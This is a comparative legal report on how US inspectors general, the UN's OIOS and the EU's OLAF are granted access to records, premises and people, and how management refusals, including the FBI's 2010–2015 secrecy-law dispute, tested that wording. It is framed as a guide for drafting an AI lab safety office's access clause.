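# Rights of access for oversight offices: how US, UN and EU rules word them, and what an AI lab's safety statute could copy

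## What is an internal oversight office, and why does its access have to be written down?

An internal oversight office audits and investigates the organisation it belongs to, with some independence from the people who run it. Its auditors check accounts and procedures, and its investigators follow up suspicions of fraud or misconduct. Examples include the inspectors general (IGs) of US federal agencies, the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) and the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF, after its French name).

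All of them depend on an access clause, the provision that gives the office the right to see records, enter premises or question staff. An artificial intelligence (AI) lab that sets up an internal safety office to check its models and training runs also has to decide in its founding rules what that office may see. The older clauses are worth studying because management (the head of the organisation and the officials under that head) has sometimes refused to comply with them.

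### Where the three offices came from

The US Congress passed the Inspector General Act on 12 October 1978. The Department of Agriculture had already run an inspector general's office from 1962 to 1974 under an administrative decision, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had had one since 1976. Paul Light, who wrote a history of the inspectors general, told a Senate committee that every department about to come under the Act sent witnesses to oppose it (Light, 2015, *Inspector General Access to Information*). The only supporter from the executive branch was Joseph Califano, the health secretary, who already had an inspector general and testified that the inspector general had caused no significant problems.

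The Justice Department's objection was constitutional. Its Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose legal opinions executive agencies treat as binding, argued in 1977 that an inspector general who answered to both the executive and Congress was "neither fish nor fowl" and violated the separation of powers. Congress gave some ground. It put each inspector general under the "general supervision" of the agency head, but it would not call that supervision "ultimate", and it barred the head from stopping an audit or investigation. (The Attorney General, among others, later got an exception for sensitive matters.)

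The UN office, OIOS, is sixteen years younger. A later United Nations document traces it to a 1993 report by the Joint Inspection Unit, an inspection body for the UN system. The report urged the UN to make oversight independent and to combine audit, inspection, evaluation and investigation. The General Assembly, in which all member states sit, created OIOS by resolution on 29 July 1994. That September, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali put the resolution into effect with a bulletin to staff, the United Nations' *Establishment of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (1994), which also contains the access clause. OIOS took over an existing inspections office with 99 posts. A United Nations budget statement (1994) on the draft resolution estimated that the change would cost $17,400, to raise the head's post by one rank. Today OIOS covers the Secretariat, five regional commissions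 and the peacekeeping missions, and it assists separately run bodies such as the UN refugee agency, according to its *Who we are*.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created OLAF in April 1999, a month after the whole Commission under Jacques Santer resigned amid accusations of fraud and conflicts of interest. The Commission had run an anti-fraud unit since 1987, but that unit could investigate only within the Commission. *The protection of the procedural rights of persons concerned by OLAF* (Ligeti, 2017) recounts that the EU's Court of Auditors criticised this limit in 1998, and that the European Parliament then called for a unit that could investigate every EU institution. The EU legislature replaced OLAF's first regulation in 2013 and amended the replacement in 2020. On 18 September 2026, the Commission adopted an evaluation that found the current regulation broadly fit for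 purpose (OLAF, 2026).

### Whom the offices answer to

The arrangements below come from the U.S. Code (which now contains the 1978 Act), the two UN documents of 1994, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 883/2013*, as amended.

| | US inspector general | OIOS | OLAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it oversees | One federal agency and its programmes | UN activities under the Secretary-General | EU institutions, bodies and agencies, plus outside firms where EU money is at stake |
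| Whom it reports to | The agency head and Congress | The Secretary-General and the General Assembly | The Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments), the Commission and the Court of Auditors |
| Who appoints its head | The President, with the Senate's consent; in some bodies, the agency head | The Secretary-General, with the General Assembly's approval | The Commission, from three names that the Parliament and the Council agree on |
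| Term | No fixed term | Five years, once | Seven years, once |
| Who can remove its head | The President (or the agency head who made the appointment), after 30 days' written notice to Congress | The Secretary-General, only for cause and with the General Assembly's approval | No removal clause; the Commission can impose discipline after consulting OLAF's Supervisory Committee |

The American head has the weakest protection. Since 2022, the notice to Congress of a removal has had to contain a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress's research arm. But the Service's *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* concludes that the Act does not appear to limit the reasons for which a President may remove an inspector general.

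On paper the UN head is much safer, because the Secretary-General cannot act alone. The UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions* (2025) reaffirmed the single five-year term in April 2025. The EU also adopted a single term in 2013, replacing a five-year term that the Commission could renew once. A head who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please whoever makes the appointment, and the European Parliament said the purpose of the change was independence. OLAF's Director-General can also sue the Commission before the EU's Court of Justice over a measure that threatens that independence. Brno Daily's *Czech Prosecutor Petr Klement Takes Over As Head of EU Anti-Fraud Office* (2026) reported that Klement, the present Director-General, took office in February 2026. He had earlier sat on the Supervisory Committee.

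### Why goodwill is not enough

Despite these safeguards, each office still belongs to the organisation it checks. An American agency head supplies the inspector general's office space, equipment and phone lines, and forwards the inspector general's budget request with the rest of the agency's. The Secretary-General presents OIOS's budget to the General Assembly, and OLAF's money comes from a line in the Commission's part of the EU budget. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the same tension in the American case. Senator Thomas Eagleton called independence the "most important" characteristic of inspectors general in the 1978 debate, yet they sit inside the agencies.

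Management also controls the evidence, because it holds the files, door keys and passwords. The congressional report on the 1978 bill, which Light quotes, explained why that is a problem even when nobody is dishonest. Agency administrators have a "natural tendency" to protect the programmes they run. Evidence of waste may embarrass a manager personally or reduce support for the programme in Congress, so managers do not always come forward with what they know.

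A manager who doesn't want to hand over a file can usually give another reason for refusing, such as a privacy law, a confidential source or a pending court case, and some of these reasons will be sound. Without a written right of access, the oversight office has to accept the refusal because it breaks no rule, but with one, someone outside the dispute can decide whether the right outweighs the manager's reason.

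The wording of an access right matters a great deal. Light reads the debates over the 1978 Inspector General Act as showing that Congress meant inspectors general to receive everything and to guard the secrets themselves. In 2015, the OLC read the Act much more narrowly in a dispute over the word "all".

A general assurance is a poor substitute for a clause. *How we work*, a page on OIOS's website, describes the office's access to staff and documents as "unrestricted", which is a fair summary of what the office believes it has. But when a manager in a field mission refuses a request, the rule they breach is in the 1994 bulletin, not on the website.

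### What there is to get access to

Access to documents is the oldest kind of access, and the US, UN and EU rules all include it. The main questions are which documents the office can see, and whether the office or management decides which are relevant.

Access to live systems is harder to define. An office can ask for an extract, which is a selection of data that management prepares, or it can have standing access, which is a continuing login to the system itself. With an extract, the office cannot easily tell what is missing. The EU regulation has separate rules for databases. Before opening an investigation, OLAF may consult an institution's databases if this is indispensable for checking an allegation, under conditions set in the institution's own internal rules (its implementing decision). Once an investigation is open, OLAF may copy data on any medium and take custody of it if it might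 otherwise disappear. For bulk data, US law exempts inspectors general from the Privacy Act's procedures for computer matching, so they can compare one set of federal records with another, such as a payment list with a list of the dead.

Access to premises matters because paper and hardware can disappear between a request and a reply. OLAF may enter the offices of EU institutions unannounced, and OIOS also has a right of access to premises. The American list of powers does not mention premises, although agents of some inspectors general can get search warrants in criminal cases.

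The three offices differ most in their access to people, who often know things that nobody wrote down. OIOS staff may go directly to anyone working under the UN's authority, who must cooperate fully. OLAF may request interviews, but Ligeti notes that it cannot summon witnesses or punish them for false statements, and anyone it interviews may decline to incriminate themselves. American inspectors general can take sworn statements and are entitled to see the agency head promptly, but their general subpoena power covers only documents, not testimony. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 115-799* supported a bill to let them compel testimony from contractors, grant recipients and former federal employees, whom an agency cannot simply instruct to talk.

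### How an office gets it

Most access begins with a request, and most of it probably ends there too. What happens after a refusal depends on the office.

An inspector general can issue subpoenas, formal demands for documents that a federal court will enforce, but only to outsiders such as contractors. For material held by federal agencies, the U.S. Code requires inspectors general to use "procedures other than subpoenas". If an agency unreasonably refuses, the inspector general must report the refusal to the agency head, who may well be behind it. The matter then goes to Congress, which can put pressure on the agency but is not a court.

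The head of OIOS may demand compliance from programme managers who refuse, delay or withhold information. The bulletin does not provide for a court to enforce the demand, so if a manager still refuses, the matter goes to the Secretary-General.

OLAF also has more force available when it inspects companies than when it investigates inside the EU institutions. If a company resists an inspection, national authorities must help OLAF's staff carry it out, with the police if appropriate and with a judge's authorisation where national law requires one. Inside the institutions, OLAF has a broad right of entry and their staff must assist it, but it has no police to call on. It cannot prosecute anyone, and its investigations end in recommendations.

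The inspectors general and OLAF have their strongest powers of compulsion over outsiders. OIOS can make demands of the UN's own managers, but the bulletin gives it no way to enforce them. To get access from its own management, each office relies largely on the wording of its access clause and on being able to complain to a superior or legislature.

### Judging whether a phrase works

A phrase in an access clause *held up* if management refused access and, with no change to the text, the office then got the material or a court or an authoritative legal officer ruled that the office must get it. The phrase *failed* if the refusal stood or lawmakers had to rewrite the text. It is *untested* if no refusal is on record.

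Suppose an agency withholds interview notes from its oversight office and cites a privacy law. The access clause's wording worked if the agency's lawyers conclude, in an opinion that binds the agency, that the clause overrides the privacy law. It failed if the office gives up. It also failed if the office gets the notes only after the legislature adds a sentence about them, because the original wording was not enough. The new sentence is then judged separately.

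This test is crude, and its main weakness is that it counts only refusals that became public. How many become public depends partly on what the offices have to report. OIOS must include in its annual report a summary of any refusal to give it information or assistance. OLAF's Director-General reports at least once a year on "problems encountered", within the limits of confidentiality. An American inspector general reports an unreasonable refusal to the agency head, and under the Inspector General Act must also cover incidents in which the agency restricted or significantly delayed access in semiannual reports to Congress. A lack of recorded refusals is therefore some evidence that managers complied, if the offices report honestly.

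Good wording may also prevent disputes. A manager whose lawyer tells him that the clause gives him no grounds to refuse will hand over the file, and nobody will write a memo about it. Some of the best phrases may therefore be in the untested column, next to phrases that no one has ever needed.

The test also misses slow compliance. If an office gets its documents a year late, the wording still passes, even if the investigation was over by then. The test also can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who uses it. An inspector general whom the President can dismiss may drop a request that an OIOS head, who has a fixed term and the General Assembly's backing, would have pursued to the end.

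## What do the three access clauses say, word by word?

Each office's access clause is only a few lines long, and small differences between the three determine which refusals a manager can defend.

### The texts in force

The American clause, section 406(a)(1) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, gives each inspector general "timely access" to "all records" and a list of other kinds of document, ending with "other materials". The right covers only material that is "available to" the agency and relates to the programmes and operations the inspector general oversees. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". This wording, called a notwithstanding clause, makes the right prevail over other laws that would limit it. Only a law that "expressly" refers to the inspector general and limits the inspector general's access can limit the right (the express-mention exception).

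Congress adopted this wording in the *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*, the year after the OLC read the older text narrowly. The opening words were unchanged in a legal publisher's copy of the U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General*, updated through Public Law 119-99, a law of the present Congress.

The UN clause is paragraphs 3 and 4 of the 1994 United Nations bulletin ST/SGB/273. Under paragraph 3, OIOS "may not be prohibited from carrying out any action" within its mandate. Paragraph 4 lets OIOS work "without any hindrance or need for prior clearance". Its staff have "direct and prompt access" to everyone who works under the UN's authority, and a right of access to "all records, documents or other materials, assets and premises". They may also obtain the information and explanations that "they consider necessary". The Secretary-General added both paragraphs when he put the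 General Assembly's resolution into effect.

The 1994 wording seems to have survived two later reorganisations of the office. The United Nations' *Organization of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (1998) lists the office's divisions and their tasks. It has no access clause, and it confirms that the 1994 bulletin also governs the office. The United Nations' *Organization of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2002) replaced it in May 2002. OIOS's *Investigations Manual*, a guide for investigators dated January 2015, still cites the 1994 bulletin as the source of the right to see people, records and premises.

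OLAF's right comes from three articles of the EU regulation. Article 4 covers open investigations inside the institutions. It gives OLAF "the right of immediate and unannounced access to any relevant information and data" that the institutions hold, and to their premises. The data must relate "to the matter under investigation". Article 6 covers database checks before an investigation opens, and Article 7 requires investigators to carry a written authorisation. The EU legislature rewrote most of Article 4 in 2020, but Article 6 and the authorisation rule still have their 2013 wording.

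| | US (section 406) | UN (1994 bulletin) | EU (Regulation 883/2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "all records" and "other materials" | "all records, documents or other materials", plus assets | "any relevant information and data", on any medium, plus accounts |
| Holder | Material "available to" the agency | No holder named | Material that the institutions hold |
| Required link | The programmes and operations that the inspector general oversees | The office's responsibilities | The matter under investigation |
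| Who judges relevance | Nobody named | OIOS staff, for information and explanations | Nobody named, but OLAF's Director-General defines the matter |
| Timing | "timely" | "direct and prompt" for people; no time word for records | "immediate and unannounced" |
| Premises | No right of entry; search warrants in criminal cases | Yes | Yes |
| Copying and custody | No rule | No rule | Both allowed |
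| Personal devices | No rule | No rule in the bulletin; guidance in OIOS's manual | Allowed under conditions |
| People | Prompt access to the agency head; sworn statements | Everyone working under the UN's authority | Interviews on request |
| Exceptions | Laws that name and limit the inspector general; grand jury material | None listed | EU rules on immunities, staff and data protection |
| After a refusal | Report to the agency head, then notice to Congress; no subpoenas against federal agencies | OIOS's head may "demand compliance"; summary in the annual report | Staff must assist; no penalty in the clause |

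### Which material, and in whose hands

OLAF can see what the institutions hold. An inspector general can see what is "available to" the agency, which is probably wider, because a file on a contractor's computer is available to any agency that can call for it. But if some other rule stops the agency's own staff from opening a file, a manager can claim that the file was never available to the agency. The UN clause names no holder, so it avoids both this argument and the narrower scope of "hold". An AI lab that trains its models on rented computers would face this choice of wording immediately, because if its statute covered only records "held by the lab", a manager could reply that the cloud company holds the logs.

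Section 406 also treats existing records differently from help that someone has to give. If an inspector general wants the agency's engineers to write a program that pulls figures out of a database, that is a request for "information or assistance" under paragraph (a)(3), and the duty to answer it is much weaker than the duty to provide records. The agency head must comply only "insofar as is practicable", and only as far as existing statutes and the agency's own regulations allow. The notwithstanding clause does not override these limits, because it covers only access to records under paragraph (a)(1). A manager can therefore benefit from describing an awkward request as a request for assistance. The weaker duty also applies when an inspector general asks a different federal agency for its files.

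An AI lab's safety office would often need this sort of assistance, for example when it wants engineers to run a new test on a model. The UN wording is a little better for that purpose because it lets OIOS obtain "explanations", so a programme manager who hands over a spreadsheet must also explain it. OLAF may request written and oral information from staff.

OIOS is also the only one of the three with a right of access to "assets", so it can count the vehicles and fuel in a peacekeeping mission as well as read the inventory. OLAF can inspect accounts. Article 8 also requires EU institutions to send OLAF any information on possible fraud without waiting for a request, a duty that the American and UN clauses don't include.

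### Who decides what is relevant

The UN clause gives the office the most control. Grammatically, "as they consider necessary" applies to "information and explanations", and the right to records in the same sentence has no relevance test of its own. Whether or not the phrase also covers records, a manager has no say in whether OIOS needs a file and can object only that the request falls outside the office's responsibilities.

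Section 406 leaves more room for argument. It lets inspectors general judge which investigations are "necessary or desirable" and whether an agency has refused something unreasonably, but it does not name anyone to decide whether a record relates to the agency's programmes. Almost everything an agency produces relates to some programme, though, so a manager would do better to dispute whether the material is available or whether another law protects it.

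OLAF's right of access depends on having a case. The Director-General may open an investigation only on "sufficient suspicion" of fraud, corruption or other illegal activity that affects the EU's finances, although an anonymous tip can be enough. He then issues a written authorisation that gives the investigation's subject, purpose and legal basis, and the investigators' powers. Data must be relevant to that subject, so the Director-General's description of the case also limits the search, and an institution has a reason to refuse a request that falls outside it. Inspectors general and OIOS also carry out audits, and can ask for records without suspecting anyone.

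OLAF has less access before a case opens. It may consult databases and sets the deadline for that access, but it must respect necessity and proportionality. Institutions must also send it the documents it needs to assess an allegation, if it explains the request in writing. Article 8 adds a duty to pass on other information "considered pertinent" to the fight against fraud, but does not specify who decides what is pertinent.

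### How fast, and through which door

None of the clauses sets a deadline in days for handing over an ordinary record. "Timely" is the weakest of the time words, because a manager who takes three weeks can usually explain why he needed them. Congress titled the 2016 provision "Full and prompt access to all documents", but the text itself uses "timely". In section 406, "prompt" applies only to meetings with the agency head.

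The UN clause does not say how soon records must be provided. It does remove a common cause of delay, since managers cannot claim to be waiting for clearance from above. The head of OIOS can also demand compliance for a delay alone.

Of the three clauses, only OLAF's grants "immediate and unannounced" access, which means OLAF need not wait or give warning. But the EU regulation also requires OLAF to inform the institution whenever its staff investigate on the premises, consult data or request information. Since visits may be unannounced, OLAF can presumably give this notice as its investigators arrive.

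Section 406 does not give inspectors general a right to enter a room, but they normally work in the agency's buildings already, so this may seldom matter. To open anything locked, their agents can seek a search warrant if the Attorney General has authorised them to do so, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. For many offices, the Attorney General must first find that the lack of police powers "significantly hampered" their work and that help from other police forces was insufficient. Congress has exempted the offices at 25 named agencies from that requirement.

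### Access to people

The UN right of access to people is the broadest on paper, but it has a gap for peacekeeping soldiers. It covers "all persons engaged in activities" under the UN's authority, which certainly includes those soldiers. According to OIOS, however, the country that sends the troops has primary responsibility for investigating them. The model agreement between the UN and those countries may restrict the UN to a preliminary inquiry until the government decides how to proceed. OIOS leads the investigation if the government agrees to that or fails to respond.

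OLAF must give a suspect at least ten working days' notice of an interview and a witness 24 hours. In an emergency, it can shorten the suspect's notice to 24 hours, or further if the suspect agrees. The suspect may bring someone to help. If a witness says something that makes him a suspect, OLAF must end the interview and start again under the stricter rules. These protections are reasonable, but they mean that OLAF can rarely interview a suspect immediately during an unannounced visit.

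Section 406 contains no general right to question an agency's staff. A 2018 bill would have let inspectors general compel testimony from contractors and former employees, but section 406 still contains no such power. As the U.S. House of Representatives described the bill, three other inspectors general would have had to review each demand before it went out, and the Attorney General would have had to receive notice.

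### Exceptions

The American clause controls who can make exceptions to it. An agency cannot create one by regulation, and neither can Congress by accident, because a general secrecy law that does not mention inspectors general has no effect on their access. A manager's lawyer has to find a statute with the right words in it. The main built-in exception covers evidence from a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides in secret whether to bring federal criminal charges. The Attorney General has 15 days to answer a request for this material and must grant it unless disclosure is likely to cause one of five harms:

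- interference with a criminal investigation or prosecution;
- interference with an undercover operation;
- exposure of a confidential source;
- a serious threat to national security;
- significant damage to US trade or economic interests.

After a denial, the Attorney General has 30 days to give Congress the reason. The Justice Department's inspector general is exempt from this procedure. Separately, a few department heads may block their inspectors general on grounds such as national security.

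Section 406 also forbids inspectors general to publish anything that the law protects from disclosure. This greatly weakens a manager's argument that a file is too sensitive to hand over, because the inspector general can read the protected information but not publish it.

The UN clause lists no exceptions, but it is weaker than that suggests because it also has no notwithstanding clause. If a manager cites another UN rule, such as one on the confidentiality of medical files, nothing in the 1994 bulletin settles which rule takes precedence. Two other paragraphs weaken the right further. OIOS must respect the individual rights of staff when it investigates, and when it deals with separately run UN bodies it must take their rules into account, "as appropriate".

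The EU legislature did nearly the opposite of Congress. The regulation applies "without prejudice" to a list of other laws, so it leaves them in full force. They include the protocol on the EU's privileges and immunities, the statute for members of the European Parliament, the staff regulations and two data protection laws. OLAF's access inside each institution must also follow that institution's own implementing decision. A manager who wants to resist OLAF therefore has more laws to cite than an American or UN manager, although most of these laws regulate how OLAF works and do not put documents off limits.

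### After a refusal

The bar on using subpoenas against federal agencies also covers the inspector general's own agency. If a contractor and an agency each hold a copy of the same contract, the inspector general can go to court to get the contractor's copy but can only request the agency's. The Act offers no other way to take an agency to court for refusing access, so judges have no role in most disputes between an inspector general and management.

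The inspector general can still report a refusal, and Congress has tightened the reporting rules. If the material has not arrived 30 days after the inspector general reports a refusal to the agency head, the inspector general must notify the committees of Congress responsible for the agency. This rule is easy to miss because it appears in the notes to section 406 in the U.S. Code, under the heading "Amendments Not Shown in Text". Congress added it to the old Act on 23 December 2022, then re-enacted the whole Act as part of title 5 four days later, using a text that did not include the change. Since 2016, inspectors general have also had to include the agency's justification when they tell Congress that access was restricted or delayed.

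The Act's ban on stopping an audit gives records little protection. An older copy of the Act, published by HUD OIG, the inspector general's office at the US housing department, uses the words "prevent or prohibit". Withholding a document is not literally the same thing, even though it can end an audit just as effectively. Paragraph 3 of the UN bulletin is better drafted on this point because it protects "any action" within the mandate, which includes asking for a file.

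According to its manual, OIOS has no subpoena or other coercive powers. It relies on the duty of UN staff to cooperate and on discipline for those who don't. Each EU institution's implementing decision must require staff to cooperate with OLAF, but the regulation sets no penalty for an institution that does not help. If a member state fails to cooperate with an OLAF inspection, the Commission may recover the funds involved.

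### One server and one phone

Suppose an oversight office suspects that an official steered a contract to a friend's company. Its investigators arrive without warning. They want a full copy of the file server's logs, which record who opened which document and when, and they want to look through the personal phone the official uses for work messages.

OLAF's investigators can enter premises if the Director-General has opened an investigation and they produce their written authorisation. OIOS's investigators can also enter, and the 1994 bulletin does not require them to carry any particular document. An inspector general's investigators may already have an office in the same building, but section 406 gives them no right to enter the server room.

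OIOS can get the logs most easily, because it may not need to visit. The United Nations' *Use of information and communication technology resources and data* (2004), a bulletin that OIOS's manual still relied on in 2015, lets the office read all of the UN's electronic data remotely without telling the staff member concerned. OIOS can skip the written request where writing one is impracticable. The IT department may designate only one technical officer and up to two alternates to help OIOS get access. Only OIOS may keep a record of the access, so managers cannot look up later which files the investigators opened. Other UN offices that want the same logs need approval from the head of management or the local chief of administration, and they must inform the staff member and his supervisor just beforehand.

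The manual is worded more cautiously than the 2004 bulletin. It requires a "legitimate need" for access and instructs investigators to consider whether the material is necessary and relevant. A request for every log on the server might fail OIOS's own test, even though managers have no right to apply that test.

OLAF can copy the contents of any data medium the institution holds, and can take custody of the data if it might disappear. The institution may object that a full set of logs includes data on hundreds of colleagues who have nothing to do with the contract. The wording supports both sides, since OLAF's right of access covers only relevant data but the sentence on copying has no such limit. If the Director-General has not yet opened a case, OLAF has to rely on Article 6 and show that the logs are "indispensable" for checking the allegation, which would make a full copy hard to defend.

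The American investigators have a good claim to the logs, which are plainly "materials" available to the agency. But section 406 gives them "access" without mentioning copies, so the agency might only let them view the logs on a screen, or give them an extract the following week. If the agency refuses outright, Congress hears about it 30 days after the inspector general reports to the agency head, by which time a system that overwrites its logs every fortnight will have destroyed them. Section 406 does not let the inspector general take custody of the logs in the meantime without a warrant. The investigators would be better off if a contractor ran the server, because they could then subpoena the contractor.

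A private phone is harder for all three offices to inspect, and only the EU regulation has a rule on private devices in its own text. OLAF may inspect the phone only to the extent that the official uses it for work, and only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the contents may be relevant. It must also follow the conditions in the institution's implementing decision. If the institution has set no conditions, it is unclear whether OLAF can inspect the phone at all.

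OIOS's manual is looser. If the official uses the phone in the office to read or store official information, investigators may copy the data on it, and the manual does not limit them to work messages. If the phone is in the office but has no connection to official systems, they need the consent of whoever has it. But the manual is only advisory and creates no rights, so OIOS would need a firmer basis if the official objected. The 2004 bulletin might provide one, since it covers equipment the UN owns or manages and equipment "otherwise used by" the UN. Whether that includes a private phone with work messages on it is open to argument.

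The American access clause hardly helps with the phone, because the agency does not own it and may be unable to get what is on it. The inspector general could subpoena the official as the phone's private owner, arguing that the ban on subpoenaing agencies does not protect their employees. Section 406 does not settle whether that argument holds for messages he wrote as part of his job. Otherwise the investigators need a search warrant, and a suspicion about a friend's company may not amount to probable cause.

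## Did "all records" override other secrecy laws in the United States?

From 1978 to 2016, the access clause of the Inspector General Act gave inspectors general "access to all records" of their agencies, but it had no rule for records that another law made secret. Inspectors general assumed that "all" included those records. In 2010, lawyers at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began to act on the opposite assumption, and Congress needed three more wordings to end the dispute. Two of them were appropriations riders, which are conditions, normally lasting one budget year, that Congress attaches to a spending law.

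| Wording | Words on conflicts with other laws | Who benefited | Reading by the OLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 Act, section 6(a)(1) | None | Every inspector general under the Act | Does not override three secrecy laws (July 2015) |
| Section 218 of the 2015 spending law | No money to deny access "unless in accordance with an express limitation of section 6(a)" | The Justice Department's inspector general | Too ambiguous to override them (July 2015) |
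| Section 540 of the 2016 spending law | No money to deny access "under any provision of law", unless that law names the inspector general and limits access | Inspectors general funded by that law | Overrides them until 30 September 2016 (April 2016) |
| Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 | Access "notwithstanding any other provision of law", with the same exception | Every inspector general under the Act | Refers to its April 2016 opinion on similar words |

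### The FBI starts checking files first

Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, had written a series of harsh reports on how the FBI used its counterterrorism powers. In 2010, FBI lawyers began telling his office that it could no longer have certain confidential records because the law protected them. Eric Lichtblau described these events in a New York Times article that Senator Ron Johnson later put into the Congressional Record, the official transcript of Congress (*Unanimous Consent Request*, 2015).

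Three of the inspector general's reviews made it necessary to settle the question, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015). The first covered Operation Fast and Furious, a gun-trafficking investigation that used a controversial technique. The second covered claims that the FBI had used a law for detaining witnesses to lock up suspects. The third covered the FBI's use of National Security Letters, which are written requests for information in counterterrorism and intelligence cases.

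The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which represents the federal inspectors general, believed that the FBI was withholding far more than grand jury evidence. Its 2011 protest to the OLC, attached to a later letter to Congress (CIGIE, 2015), lists wiretap material, taxpayer information and credit reports. The FBI was even withholding material because of non-disclosure agreements, memoranda of understanding and court orders.

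CIGIE also understood that FBI staff might be reading files for relevance before releasing them. It objected that such a check slows the work and lets the organisation under review decide what matters. The check also reveals to officials what the investigators are looking for, so records could disappear and informants could be in danger.

The FBI based its defence on the Act, which requires inspectors general to report to the agency head when information is "unreasonably refused". The FBI inferred that reasonable refusals are allowed. CIGIE replied that "unreasonably" only means that an inspector general need not report every trivial refusal.

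By November 2015, the Justice Department inspector general's office was saying that the restrictions had hindered 14 of its investigations, including one into how agencies shared intelligence before the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings. The department answered that it knew of no case where the inspector general had requested legally protected information and not received it. Both statements could be true, because a delay can seriously harm an investigation even if the inspector general eventually receives all the information.

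Some of the delay had little to do with secrecy laws. The Drug Enforcement Administration took more than 11 months to give the inspector general all its records, including senior officials' emails, for a review of its agents' part in fatal shootings of unarmed civilians in Honduras. A senior Justice Department official blamed the agency's culture and denied that the new legal restrictions were the cause.

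### What the secrecy laws already allowed

The department asked the OLC for a ruling in 2011, withdrew the request the following March and asked again in May 2014. The OLC answered on 20 July 2015. Its opinion dealt with three laws:

- the federal wiretap law, which restricts who may see intercepted calls and messages;
- Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which keeps grand jury evidence secret;
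- section 626 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which limits what the FBI may do with the financial details it collects through National Security Letters.

Officials who break these secrecy laws risk discipline, damages, contempt of court or, in some wiretap cases, prosecution. An official who received a request from the inspector general could therefore face two contradictory duties, with penalties only for breaching secrecy. The OLC started from the principle that two laws on the same subject should both take effect where possible. Before asking which law prevailed, it therefore asked whether the secrecy laws had exceptions wide enough to give the inspector general access, and found that they mostly did.

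The wiretap law allows one "investigative or law enforcement officer" to share material with another if this is appropriate to the official duties of either. The OLC had decided in 1990 that the inspector general's agents count as investigative officers because they can investigate crimes such as bribery, and in 2000 that "official duties" means law enforcement duties. The inspector general argued that sharing was always allowed because every employee has an official duty to cooperate with him. The OLC rejected this argument because it would have left the "official duties" limit with almost no effect.

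It did accept a narrower argument, that senior officials enforce the law when they supervise investigators and set policy for them, and that the inspector general's reviews help them do so. The department could therefore share wiretap material for any review of how it prevents, investigates or prosecutes crime, and for a misconduct inquiry with a reasonable prospect of uncovering a crime. All three reviews that had started the dispute met this standard.

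Grand jury evidence was a harder case. Rule 6(e) lets prosecutors share it with "an attorney for the government" for that attorney's own duties, and a federal judge in Oklahoma had allowed the inspector general's lawyers to use this exception in 1998 and 1999. The OLC disagreed with the judge, whose one-page orders did not analyse the phrase. It read the phrase as covering only lawyers who could conduct a prosecution. The Inspector General Act forbids agency heads to give inspectors general any of the agency's operating work, which at the Justice Department includes prosecution. On the OLC's reading, this ban, which protects the independence of inspectors general, also prevented their lawyers from using the exception. The department's own ethics lawyers, who act for the Attorney General, could probably still use it.

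Another exception to grand jury secrecy restored most of the access. It lets a government attorney share grand jury evidence with any government staff she considers necessary to help her enforce criminal law. The OLC concluded that senior officials could use this exception for reviews that would help them supervise law enforcement. But the attorney must make the decision herself, so an investigator's access depends on someone the report may criticise. She must also give the court the recipients' names, and they may use the evidence only to help her enforce criminal law.

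Section 626 lets the FBI share credit information where this is necessary to approve or conduct a foreign counterintelligence investigation. The department's National Security Division already received this information for its reviews of the FBI, which the division had modelled on the inspector general's. The OLC saw no reason to treat the inspector general's reviews differently.

Material remained closed if it was sought for work with little or no connection to law enforcement or counterintelligence. The OLC's examples were a review of the department's civil litigation, a routine financial audit and a check on record-keeping. An auditor checking whether an FBI office filed its wiretap recordings properly probably could not see the recordings.

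### Why "all" was not enough

For this remaining material, the OLC had to decide which law prevailed, and it relied on two rules of interpretation.

Some secrecy laws protect sensitive personal information, and the OLC and the courts will not assume that Congress meant to open that information to a new reader unless Congress clearly said so. In *Illinois v. Abbott & Associates* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an antitrust law entitling state attorneys general to "any investigative files", to the extent permitted by law, did not give them grand jury files. The Court would not infer such access without an affirmative expression of Congress's intent. By 2015 the OLC had applied similar reasoning to wiretaps, tax returns and census answers, and that year it extended the rule to credit information.

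The other rule is that a specific law beats a general one, whichever came first. Each of the three secrecy laws covers a narrow class of information and sets out exactly who may receive it and when, while Section 6(a)(1) covered every kind of record an agency might have. The OLC had used the same rule in 1988, when it decided that a ban on releasing trade secrets prevailed over the right of Congress's audit office to get information from agencies.

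Under both rules, the inspector general could win only if the 1978 Act clearly stated that it overrode other laws. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) found no such statement. The Act did not mention wiretaps or grand juries, and it had no notwithstanding clause, although Congress often writes them. The 1993 Brady Act, for example, let the Attorney General collect information for background checks on gun buyers "notwithstanding any other law", and the OLC had held in 1996 that these words overrode the Privacy Act.

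The OLC agreed that the word "all", read literally, would cover every record. But it had already decided in 1997 that a law giving the Director of Central Intelligence "all intelligence related to the national security" did not give him grand jury evidence. In 2002, the Supreme Court similarly held that a law letting federal courts hear "all other claims" in a case did not cover claims against states that had not agreed to be sued.

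The history of the Act also supported the OLC's reading. The Senate committee's 1978 report called the access clause a "broad mandate", but "subject, of course, to the provisions of other statutes, such as the Privacy Act". The House had passed a version that would have exempted inspectors general from some of the Privacy Act's limits, but the Senate removed the exemption. If "all records" had already overridden every secrecy law, the House would not have needed that exemption.

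The OLC took no view on any secrecy law other than these three, and did not say whether the department could withhold material that they allowed it to share. It gave no support to the FBI's refusals based on non-disclosure agreements or memoranda of understanding.

### Section 218 and the trouble with "express"

Congress had already tried to help with a spending law passed in December 2014. Section 218 barred the Justice Department from using that year's money to deny its inspector general timely access to all records, except "in accordance with an express limitation of section 6(a)" of the Inspector General Act. The inspector general had to report any breach to the appropriations committees within five days.

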